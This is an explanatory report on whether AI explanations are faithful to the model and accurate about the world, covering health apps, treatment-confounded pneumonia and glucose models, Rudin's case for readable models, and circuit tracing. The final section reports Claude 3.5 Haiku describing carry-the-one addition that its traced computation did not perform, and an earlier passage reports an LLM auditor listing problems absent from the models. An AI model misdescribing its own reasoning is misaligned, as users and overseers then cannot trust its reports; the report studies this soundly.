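# Faithfulness of AI-generated explanations to the model and to the real world

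## What an explanation can be true to: the model or the world

Many health applications that use artificial intelligence (AI) give users a result and a reason for it. A sleep app predicts a bad night and gives something the user did as the reason. A risk calculator puts a person's chance of a heart attack at 12% and lists what raised the figure. A chatbot suggests a diagnosis and gives reasons for it. These reasons are explanations, and they can be right or wrong about two different things: how the system reached its result, and what is happening in the reader's body and life.

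Researchers call an explanation's correctness about the system *faithfulness*. Its correctness about medicine, the user and the effects of acting has no settled name, so this report calls it *accuracy about the world*. Lay users, meaning people without medical or machine-learning training who use a health application for themselves, can seldom check either. They can judge an explanation's *plausibility* by reading it, which is how convincing it seems, whether or not it is faithful or accurate.

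### Where explanations come from

A predictive model is software that uses known facts about a case, such as age, blood pressure or hours slept, to estimate something unknown. The facts are called *features*, and the estimate is called the *prediction*. Developers usually build a model by running a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit the known outcomes of thousands of past cases. The procedure keeps any pattern that improves the fit, whether or not the pattern reflects a cause.

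Some models are simple enough that the model itself, or a line of it, is the explanation. An example is a scoring sheet that adds two points for smoking and one for age over 60. But in the opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still needs to be tested. Researchers had treated attention weights, which set how heavily a language system draws on each word at one stage of its computation, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on this.

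Developers explain models too large to read by applying a separate method afterwards. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) describes the two methods that dominate applied research, SHAP and LIME. SHAP gives each feature an *attribution*, a number for how much that feature raised or lowered a particular prediction. It calculates this number, called a Shapley value, by averaging the feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. The attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. If the average user of a sleep app has a 30% chance of a bad night and tonight's forecast is 55%, the attributions must total 25 points, for example +20 for a phone charged late, +8 for a short night yesterday and −3 for a quiet room. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the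 model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can also explain itself in words. Such a *self-explanation* may be step-by-step reasoning, a list of the words that mattered most, or a statement of what would have changed the answer (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, 2024). *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model produces this explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about how that process ran. The explanation can therefore miss the cause of a correct answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), only 19.2% of the symptoms that clinical models cited had driven their answers.

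### Faithfulness, and the trouble with measuring it

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and they insist on distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility. They argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell just by looking that an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

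An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. A hypothetical system could highlight words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answers, choosing random content words when an answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, distrust those answers, and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decided.

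Jacovi and Goldberg's other main point is that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so on some inputs it will diverge from what the model does. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one, as many papers already had. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, a sleep app's explanations might be quite faithful for people with regular hours but much less so for shift workers.

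There is still no agreed scale for how faithful an explanation is. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure, *sufficiency*, is how far the model's score falls when only the features named in the explanation are kept. A small fall indicates a more faithful explanation. Another, *comprehensiveness*, is how far the score falls when those features are deleted, so a large fall is better.

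An invented sleep model shows how being true to the model can conflict with being true to the world. Its score starts at 10% and rises by 60 percentage points if the phone was put on charge late, the screen was in use after midnight, or both. An evening full of notifications adds another 20 points. A user with all three scores 90%. One explanation of that score names the late charging, and another names the notifications.

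| Explanation | Score with only this feature kept | Score with this feature deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Late charging | 70% (falls by 20) | 90% (no fall) |
| Notifications | 30% (falls by 60) | 70% (falls by 20) |

The charging explanation scores better on sufficiency, while the one based on notifications does better on comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately represents the model" does not specify which comparisons count, and that the choice must depend partly on how the explanation will be used. A lay user who wonders whether plugging the phone in earlier would have improved the forecast needs the deletion test, which shows that it would not have.

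### Accuracy about the world

An explanation in a health app can be wrong about medical facts, the user's circumstances, or what would happen if the user acted on it. For example, "Your 5 pm coffee will keep you up" implies that caffeine can disrupt sleep, that the user has coffee at 5 pm, and that skipping it would help them sleep.

There is good evidence that coffee in large amounts can keep people up. Gardiner, Weakley and colleagues (2024), in *Dose and timing effects of caffeine on subsequent sleep*, gave 23 healthy men capsules containing 100 mg of caffeine (about one cup of coffee), 400 mg, or a placebo, at 12, 8 or 4 hours before bed. The 100 mg dose had no significant effect on sleep, even when taken four hours before bed. The 400 mg dose delayed sleep when taken within 12 hours of bedtime.

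Whether the coffee will keep *this* user up depends on how much she drank and how quickly her body clears caffeine, which varies widely with genes. The men in the trial were moderate coffee drinkers aged between 18 and 40, so the cut-offs may not apply to her. If she had one ordinary cup six hours before bed, the trial gives little reason to think that skipping it would make her sleep longer. Her own impressions can't reliably show whether coffee disrupts her sleep, because the men rated their sleep significantly worse only after taking 400 mg four hours before bed, although the recordings also showed disruption from doses taken earlier.

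Predictive models most easily go wrong on claims about how to act. A model can forecast well from a pattern that would make terrible advice. For example, a hospital model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower risk because doctors had treated them more intensively.

### One forecast, four explanations

A hypothetical sleep app uses a model that has learned that plugging in a phone late tends to precede a bad night. Such an app is plausible. *The Feasibility of Using Smartphone Sensors to Track Insomnia, Depression, and Anxiety* describes a real Android app, Best Effort Sleep, that estimates sleep from light, sound, phone use and whether the phone is lying still. Its estimates get worse when the owner forgets to recharge the phone. In the hypothetical app, a user plugs in her phone at 00:40 and the app forecasts a bad night. Its developers could have it display any of four sentences.

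| Sentence on the screen | Faithful to the model? | Accurate about the world? |
|---|---|---|
| "You charged your phone late." | Yes | Names no cause of bad sleep |
| "Your 5 pm coffee will keep you up." | No, the model has no coffee data | Perhaps |
| "Late charging usually means a late bedtime, which shortens sleep." | Yes, as to the charging | Yes, if it fits this user |
| "It is a full moon." | No | No, tonight the moon is a crescent |

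The sentence about charging gives exactly what moved the forecast. She did charge her phone late, but charging a phone doesn't keep anyone awake. A user who takes it as the cause will plug her phone in at nine and still stay up until one, which will improve her forecast but not her sleep. The sentence is still useful, because if she had instead been asleep by ten and her partner had plugged the phone in later, she could see at once that the forecast was based on a mistake.

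The coffee sentence gives her no such chance. It may be true, and cutting down might help her. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strong here, since giving up a large late coffee is safe enough. The harm is that she gives up the coffee, sees no change in the forecast because the app cannot register what she did, and draws the wrong lesson about coffee.

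Linking late charging to a late bedtime can meet both standards, as long as the app distinguishes what the model used from what was added. The model used the charging time, and a developer or a language model added the link to bedtime from general knowledge. The app could say, "This forecast used the time you plugged in your phone. People who charge late often go to bed late, and that shortens sleep." Without that distinction, she will assume that the app measured her bedtime.

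The sentence about the moon is unfaithful to the model, which has no lunar data, and wrong about the world, because the moon tonight is not full. It would fail on both counts even if the moon does affect human sleep, which scientists dispute. Rodríguez Ferrante, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Lunar gravity predicts sleep timing*, report later sleep around peaks in lunar and solar gravity, which can come at full or new moon. Some users would still find the sentence plausible. Plausibility also varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical terms may convince a lay person where a doctor would spot flawed reasoning.

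Explanations like the coffee sentence are common. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) distinguish explaining why an answer is correct from explaining why the model gave it. Chatbots do the first by default. Asked whether grapefruit is safe with a certain medicine, a chatbot may describe how the fruit slows the drug's breakdown. A pharmacist can check that in a reference book, but finding out why the chatbot said so requires experiments on the model. Readers easily confuse the two kinds of explanation, and a justification is persuasive whether or not the answer is correct. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that adding explanations made participants rely more on both the model's correct and incorrect answers.

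A model can also give a perfectly faithful explanation of how it reached a wrong answer, which is what someone looking for the fault would want.

### When understanding a model teaches something about the world

An explanation can be completely faithful to a model and still teach its reader little about what the model represents, such as sleep or disease. In the most widely echoed account of this problem, *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that a model yields understanding of a phenomenon only to the extent that scientific evidence connects the two. She calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

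Her starting point is a fully transparent model. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin when fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This showed only that segregation could arise from individual preferences, and finding out whether it does took surveys of real people decades later.

Sullivan then compares two medical models that are equally opaque. Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of over 700,000 patients, predicted 78 conditions more accurately than its rivals, but did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that the frequency of diabetes tests was of little use for prediction because doctors screen for the disease at routine check-ups. Sullivan infers that the model was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order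 tests, so its predictions reveal little about why people fall ill. The other model classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or harmless. Dermatologists already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the model's results can add to their understanding, at least for white skin, which made up most of the training images. Making Deep Patient transparent would not supply evidence of this kind. Even a perfectly faithful explanation might be only that "this patient has had many tests", which would not help the patient understand the disease.

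Jensen (2025) disputes this diagnosis in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. She argues that machine-learning models, unlike Schelling's checkerboard, are already grounded in data, and that we instead lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the patterns they find. She calls this *mechanism uncertainty*. Her term seems to fit the sleep app better, because late charging does go with bad nights, but the mechanism connecting them is unknown. A user needs to know that mechanism to decide what to change. On either account, the missing evidence has to come from outside the model.

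Trained researchers often skip this step. Wang and colleagues reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that about 42.5% read the explanations as evidence about the world, such as what makes customers leave. They then used simulated data with known relationships to test whether the explanations recovered each feature's direction and relative importance. The explanations often did, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. High predictive accuracy was necessary for recovering the true relationships but did not guarantee it.

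The main cause was correlation between features. When two features are correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, and their explanations will then differ. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the attributions of several such models and treating disagreement as a warning. Even agreement gives only a hypothesis to test by other means, and a lay user with only one app cannot make the comparison.

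### The two standards in health AI

Specialists want explanations to be true to both the model and the world, at least to some extent. In *Explainable AI*, Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024) ran a Delphi study, a survey in rounds that lets experts revise their views after feedback, on what makes a good explanation in health AI. Of the 135 people invited, 39 clinicians, developers and theorists of explanation took part, 32 of them in the second round. In that round, 88% rated "context aware" as important (5 or more on a 7-point scale) and 84% rated "faithful" as important, a difference of one person.

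The study defines "context aware" as relevance to the decision at hand, not accuracy about the world, so the coffee sentence could meet the definition. The property closest to truth about the world is "causal". Although 72% rated it as important, the study placed it among the desirable extras, partly because developers objected that a model built on correlations often cannot supply causes. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge that the study included no patients.

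In *Evaluating Explainability*, four scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, score the standards separately (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026). They propose four tests for explanations in medical imaging: consistency under small changes to the image, plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness) and usefulness. The article gives their own views, not FDA policy. By "plausibility" they mean agreement with what experts have established, such as the known location of a tumour, so it is closer to accuracy about the world than to persuasiveness.

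They applied the first three tests to two methods that highlight the image regions that supposedly mattered to the model. The test images were 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the model in turn to see what each contributes, and Eigen CAM extracts the dominant pattern from the model's internal maps. Ablation CAM's highlights were closer to the real lesions. It also did better on fidelity, because disturbing the regions it highlighted changed the model's decisions, while disturbing those highlighted by Eigen CAM made little difference.

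Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that uses the image background to tell sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights the background scores low on plausibility and high on fidelity. This example is hard to reconcile with their recommended order of testing, in which a method must pass a plausibility test and then a fidelity test before clinicians try it out. A method that correctly showed the classifier's reliance on the background could fail the first test, even though it had found the fault a regulator would most want to know about.

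## Risk and glucose models that mistake the effects of treatment

A model built from medical records learns what happened to patients after doctors treated them. If doctors treat the sickest people most intensively and the treatment works, the records can make a dangerous illness look harmless. They can also make a helpful drug look harmful, because people take more of it when they are unwell. Both patterns are cases of *treatment confounding*. If a model has learned one of them, a faithful explanation of the model will include it.

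### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, researchers centred on the University of Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, which is cheaper than hospital and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die. The data covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia at 78 US hospitals, of whom about 11% died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of these patients, using 46 features such as age, blood pressure and asthma, and tested them on the other 4,352. The eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

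*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes in detail one of the eight methods, a program that wrote if-then rules. The program generated many candidate rules and then chose a subset, counting a death among "low-risk" patients as much worse than an unnecessary "high-risk" label. With that penalty set at 30 to 1, the rules labelled 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%.

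The program also learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). The researchers asked the project's doctors about this odd rule. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which was so effective that fewer of them died. This explanation is convincing, but it rests on the doctors' judgement rather than on a comparison of asthma patients with and without intensive care.

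An example with invented numbers shows how the rule arises. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care and 5% would die with it, while 10% of other pneumonia patients would die with or without it.

| | Deaths per 1,000 with the care hospitals gave | Deaths per 1,000 at home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 50 | 200 |
| Patients without asthma | 100 | 100 |

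Hospital records contain only the left-hand column. A model trained on them gives asthma patients a 5% risk, and 5% of them do die. Testing the model on more hospital patients can't reveal the problem, because those patients had intensive care too. More data would only make the 5% estimate more precise. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would be among the first sent home, and four times as many of them would die.

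Cooper and colleagues knew that they lacked data on how the same patients would have fared at home. They explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would provide the ideal data, but they judged it unethical because it would probably send some severely ill people home.

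Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the team decided not to try them on patients because they are hard to inspect. The team could have corrected the networks for asthma, but it couldn't know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so have looked safe. The team used logistic regression instead, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. That model had also learned the asthma rule, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

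### Reading the model's curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a *generalized additive model*, which replaces each fixed weight with a curve. Their version also allows for pairs of features that act together:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

p is the predicted probability of death, and the left-hand side expresses it on the log-odds scale. The baseline, β₀, is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points to add or subtract for each value of one feature, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer, and can be drawn as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs.

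With a baseline risk of 10%, β₀ is about −2.20. In the real model, being 86 adds 0.35, so an otherwise average 86-year-old has a total of −1.85, or a risk of 13.6%. The invented death rates above would give asthma a term of about −0.75. If the same patient had asthma, her total would fall to −2.60 and her risk to 6.9%.

An explanation read directly from such a model is necessarily faithful to it, because the terms the reader sees are the ones the computer adds up. Methods such as SHAP and LIME instead summarise a model from outside. "Your asthma lowered your risk score by 0.75" would be an exact report of the calculation, but it would be dangerously misleading to someone deciding whether to go to hospital.

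This readability did not reduce the model's accuracy. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The additive model with pairs scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that is much harder to read.

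The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since people with these conditions may get earlier and more aggressive care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to the list, and says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The model predicts deaths given the care people usually get, which is what an insurer needs, but it does not predict what will happen to a patient who stays at home.

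Some readable models are more likely than others to miss such patterns. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compares several kinds of additive model on intensive-care records. Those built from decision trees showed sudden changes in risk at systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which probably reflect the points at which doctors intervene. Models with very smooth curves tended to miss these changes. A curve can also extend over values for which there are no data. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate coded as zero, which meant "normal or not measured". No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, although the curve runs through that range. If an app used this curve to explain the risk of a user with a pulse of 70, its number would not be based on any patient with a recorded rate near hers.

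### Glucose forecasts that get insulin backwards

People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin from outside the body to lower their blood glucose. A pump delivers a steady background supply (*basal* insulin) and larger single doses (*boluses*) for meals or high readings. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures or death, and too little lets glucose rise, sometimes to life-threatening levels. Software that forecasts glucose could warn users before it falls too low or help them choose a dose.

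Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, tested whether glucose forecasting models correctly predict the effect of insulin. They used a simulator of adults with type 1 diabetes, in which a version of a commercial pump controller, Control-IQ, set the doses. The controller gives more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so in the simulated records insulin was positively correlated with later glucose (0.451 for basal insulin and 0.458 for boluses). When the researchers reran the same episodes with the same meals and changed only the insulin, the correlations became −0.931 and −0.904. The reruns show the outcome for the same patient under different treatment, which the pneumonia records lacked.

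The forecasters had trained only on the ordinary records. Namazi and Shakeri gave them pairs of insulin plans and checked whether they predicted the right direction of change in glucose after four hours. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Forecaster | Right direction, basal | Right direction, bolus | Typical error in the effect of basal insulin (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX (linear formula) | 4.7% | 85.7% | 141 |
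| AttenGluco (neural network) | 5.5% | 61.7% | 98 |
| Glimmer* (neural network) | 5.6% | 73.4% | 100 |
| PatchMLP (neural network) | 5.9% | 76.4% | 100 |
| iTransformer (neural network) | 6.1% | 47.8% | 98 |
| GRU (neural network) | 9.5% | 76.2% | 87 |
| DLinear (linear, ignores insulin) | No response | No response | 52 |

Six of the seven models got the direction of basal insulin's effect wrong more than 90% of the time. Their errors were large for a quantity that patients try to keep between 70 and 180 mg/dL. DLinear, whose glucose forecast cannot depend on insulin, had the smallest error. Most models did better on boluses, perhaps because the misleading pattern in the records was weaker there. Each extra unit of basal insulin went with a rise of 65.5 mg/dL in the records, but in the simulator it actually lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. Each extra unit of bolus insulin went with a rise of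 7.5 mg/dL in the records and actually lowered glucose by 3.3 mg/dL.

Models that got the direction right could still choose doses poorly. ARIMAX, the best of them at predicting the direction for boluses, picked the best of 14 bolus options in only 6% of episodes. The most successful forecaster at this task, Glimmer*, did so in 31%. Always making the same adjustment would have been right 47.5% of the time, although the researchers could identify that adjustment only with hindsight. They also warn that measuring outcomes for only four hours may have favoured large doses, because any low glucose after that was not counted.

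These were virtual patients with pumps, but someone who injects extra insulin whenever her reading is high will create the same pattern in her own data. An app with one of these forecasters might then display the message "Your forecast is high because you have had more insulin than usual." That explanation could be entirely faithful to the model. If she asked what would bring the forecast down, the faithful answer would be less insulin, and following it would raise her glucose. Someone with years of experience would probably spot the mistake and stop trusting the app, but a newly diagnosed person, or a grandparent looking after a child with diabetes, might not.

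Real users' data can produce similar confusion. In *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Emerson, McConville and Guy (2023) trained a neural network on about 1.6 million samples from 18 people who ran do-it-yourself automated insulin systems. It predicted glucose better than the Hovorka model, a widely used set of physiological equations, but its SHAP attributions indicated that it had confused the roles of insulin and carbohydrates. People often take insulin when they eat, so the two rise together, and some meals go unlogged. Correlated inputs also make attributions harder to interpret, so Namazi and Shakeri's controlled changes are the cleaner test, even though their patients were simulated.

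Namazi and Shakeri also looked at low-glucose warnings in records from four clinical trials with real patients. With a target of two false alarms a day, the forecasters gave at least 15 minutes' notice of 49.5% of the lows that began within half an hour after a bolus, compared with 67.6% of other lows. Nobody has shown that treatment confounding causes this gap, but a reassuring forecast just after a dose is less reliable than the app's average accuracy suggests.

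### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct repair is to change the curve by hand. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors redraw an additive model's curves on screen and immediately see how its accuracy changes. They worked with a physician to edit the pneumonia model so that having asthma neither raised nor lowered the score. They called this edit conservative, since one could argue that asthma should raise the score.

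In the invented example, the edit would raise an asthma patient's predicted risk from 5% to about 10%, when her risk at home is 20%. This would remove the false reassurance, but the prediction would still be half what it should be, and hospital records cannot show how much to add. The edited model would also do worse on a standard test, because it would predict 10% for a group in which 5% died, so a developer who judged the edit by accuracy alone would undo it. Other features, such as wheezing or the patient's number of diseases (which includes asthma), might also preserve part of the pattern.

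Such edits may barely reduce measured accuracy. The pneumonia model predicted a much lower risk of death for people over 100 than for people slightly younger, probably because the data included so few people that old. After their risk was raised to match that of the slightly younger group, accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 patients. The edit affected 28 of these patients, including two survivors whom the model now wrongly predicted would die. The tool also showed that those affected were disproportionately women, who tend to live longer.

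The larger drawback is that the model now depends on the editor's judgement. Wang, Kale and colleagues tried GAM Changer with seven data scientists, using a model of loan repayment. Five thought one unusual stretch of a curve made sense, but two of those five flattened it anyway. One participant worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted. The tool keeps a record of every edit, which helps an auditor. A lay user would need a simpler explanation, such as "Doctors adjusted this part of the score because hospital records were misleading."

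Glucose forecasting models can be fixed in a different way, because scientists already know a lot about how insulin works and can build that knowledge into the model. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, divided a neural network into 13 parts and matched each to one quantity in a glucose simulator, such as insulin in the liver. During training, they copied the value of one part from one patient's case into another's and adjusted the network until its output changed as the simulator's did. This rewards the network for responding correctly to changes, which ordinary training does not do. It also reduced typical forecasting errors by about 16 mg/dL at 30 minutes after a meal and 23 mg/dL at 45 minutes, with smaller gains later.

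However, Esponera and Cinà tested the network on only 30 virtual patients, and they point out that the method will copy any mistake in the simulator. They used a 2008 version because later ones lacked a suitable academic licence, and its rate of low-glucose episodes does not fully match the rate in clinical trials. They also had to delete some terms from its equations to remove loops. The Hovorka equations that Emerson and colleagues used are a purely physiological model with the roles of insulin and carbohydrates built in, but they predicted real users' glucose less accurately than the neural network that got those roles wrong.

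Developers can also have a language model look for patterns that contradict medical knowledge. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models can describe additive models and help debug them. Liu and Yang (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some flaws reversed a well-established risk factor, so that age or unconsciousness, for instance, seemed to protect patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could get predictions from each model but could not see inside it, and nobody told it to expect planted flaws. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs.

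It also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% failed. Most of the failures described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model, so someone has to sort through them. A script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaws to look for when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors.

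An asthma rule would be a good target for this kind of audit because it contradicts something medical textbooks state clearly. Confounding that nobody expects is harder to find. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 surprising relationships in the unaltered models, and only 11% held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of features. Even checking against later patients would not catch treatment confounding, because the asthma pattern would hold up very well in them as long as hospitals kept treating asthma the same way.

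The easiest option is to leave the model alone and attach a warning. The pneumonia app could display, "In hospital records, people with asthma died less often, probably because they received intensive care. This does not mean that you are safe at home." This explanation is faithful to the model and accurate about the world. But the app would still show a risk of 5%, and the user would have to ignore the number she came for in order to follow the warning. Warnings suit forecasts that people can use without changing their treatment. A glucose app could warn the user that its forecast assumes her normal dosing habits and that she must not use it to choose a dose.

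Better data would help more than any of these. Cooper and colleagues planned to use records of pneumonia patients treated at home as well as in hospital. They also suggested a trial that would randomly give some doctors the prediction tool and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Records from both settings would supply some of the missing outcomes, but doctors would still have sent the sicker patients to hospital.

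### Rudin's case for readable models

The pneumonia project chose a readable model over a more accurate network, and some researchers now defend that choice as a general rule. Their best-known advocate, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build models people can read, rather than use black boxes, for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. A black box is a model that is too complicated to understand or that a company keeps secret.

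Her main argument is that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful to it. If it were, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell. An explanation can even predict a model's outputs well while naming features that the model never uses. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

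She also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure. The medical evidence here supports her. The additive model had the highest AUC on the pneumonia data, and in Liu and Yang's stroke study, logistic regression did slightly better than the neural networks.

That study also weakens one of Rudin's arguments a little. GPT-6 Astra found planted flaws in black-box models by requesting only their predictions, so a developer can find some dangerous patterns without a readable model. It also wrote simplified versions of the models that reproduced, on average, 97.6% of the variation in their outputs. But these versions typically had 128 terms, more than twice as many as the readable pneumonia model, and they were least accurate for neural networks. Rudin could fairly reply that anyone willing to read 128 terms might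 as well have started with a readable model.

The asthma rule shows a limit to what Rudin's proposal can achieve. The rule-based program, logistic regression and the additive model were all readable, and all of them learned it. Among the glucose forecasters, ARIMAX was the worst at predicting the effect of basal insulin, even though it is a linear formula far simpler than the neural networks. Rudin herself notes that "explanation" in her field refers to how a model works rather than how the world works. Her definition of an interpretable model does include models that developers have forced to obey known facts, so a developer could, for example, forbid any curve in which more insulin raises glucose. This works only for facts that someone already knows and thinks to include.

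Readability helps when the reader knows enough to recognize an error. The Pittsburgh researchers could see that the asthma rule was strange, and they had doctors to ask, but similar effects for chest pain and lung disease still went unnoticed for about twenty years. A lay user who reads "asthma: lower risk" in a health app is less likely to catch the error, and if she has asthma, she has reason to hope it is true.

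## How a language model adds, and how it says it adds

The pneumonia model's explanations could accurately describe the model and still be dangerously wrong about asthma. Language models can fail in the opposite way, by giving sound reasons that had little to do with how they reached the answer. The clearest example is an addition problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model made by Anthropic, where they worked. When they asked it for 36 + 59, it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

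Schools teach addition this way, and anyone can use the method to check the answer. But the computation the researchers had traced looked quite different.

### What the model did with 36 + 59

To add 36 and 59, the model ran several calculations in parallel. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimated a total near 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results pointed to 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. A third, moderately precise calculation also contributed. The researchers found no step that carried a 1.

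The model did combine the 6 and the 9, as it said, but the carrying it described seems to have come from somewhere other than its calculation.

The part of the model that handles 6 and 9 is also used outside arithmetic problems. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a citation, it helped work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Other models may add differently. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research in which Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, represents numbers as positions on several circles and uses the same mechanism for plain sums, months, weekdays and clock times. A reader could not tell from a textbook account of carrying which method a model had used.

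When a chatbot explains a sum, it hardly matters if the explanation misdescribes how the model added. Suppose a user with diabetes asks for the total carbohydrate in two meals, 36 g and 59 g. The chatbot says it carried the one. Even though the model didn't add that way, she can follow the same steps on paper and confirm that the answer is 95 g. The mismatch matters more when she can't check an answer herself and relies on the explanation to judge how carefully the chatbot reached it.

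### How the researchers traced the sum

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between words, and units called neurons then process the information at each word. Neurons are hard to interpret because many do several unrelated jobs.

The researchers therefore trained a substitute for the neurons to reproduce their output with only a few components active at a time. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million components. (Researchers call these components "features", but this report uses that word only for a model's inputs.) To find out what each component did, they looked at the texts that activated it. For addition, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each component.

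They then rebuilt the model's calculation for a single prompt. They copied the attention from the original model and added a correction wherever the substitute's output was off, so that the final answer matched exactly. This let them calculate how much each component, s, contributed to a later one, t:

contribution of s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is how active the earlier component is, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to the later component on this prompt. The researchers drew a graph of the calculation by following the largest contributions back from the answer. They usually discarded about nine-tenths of the components, which reduced the behaviour the graph explained by about 20%.

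Finally, the researchers tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the components for "ends in 6", Claude confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Its estimate of the total's size stayed mostly intact, which is good evidence against carrying, because in the school method the tens depend on what is carried from the ones. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Claude answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

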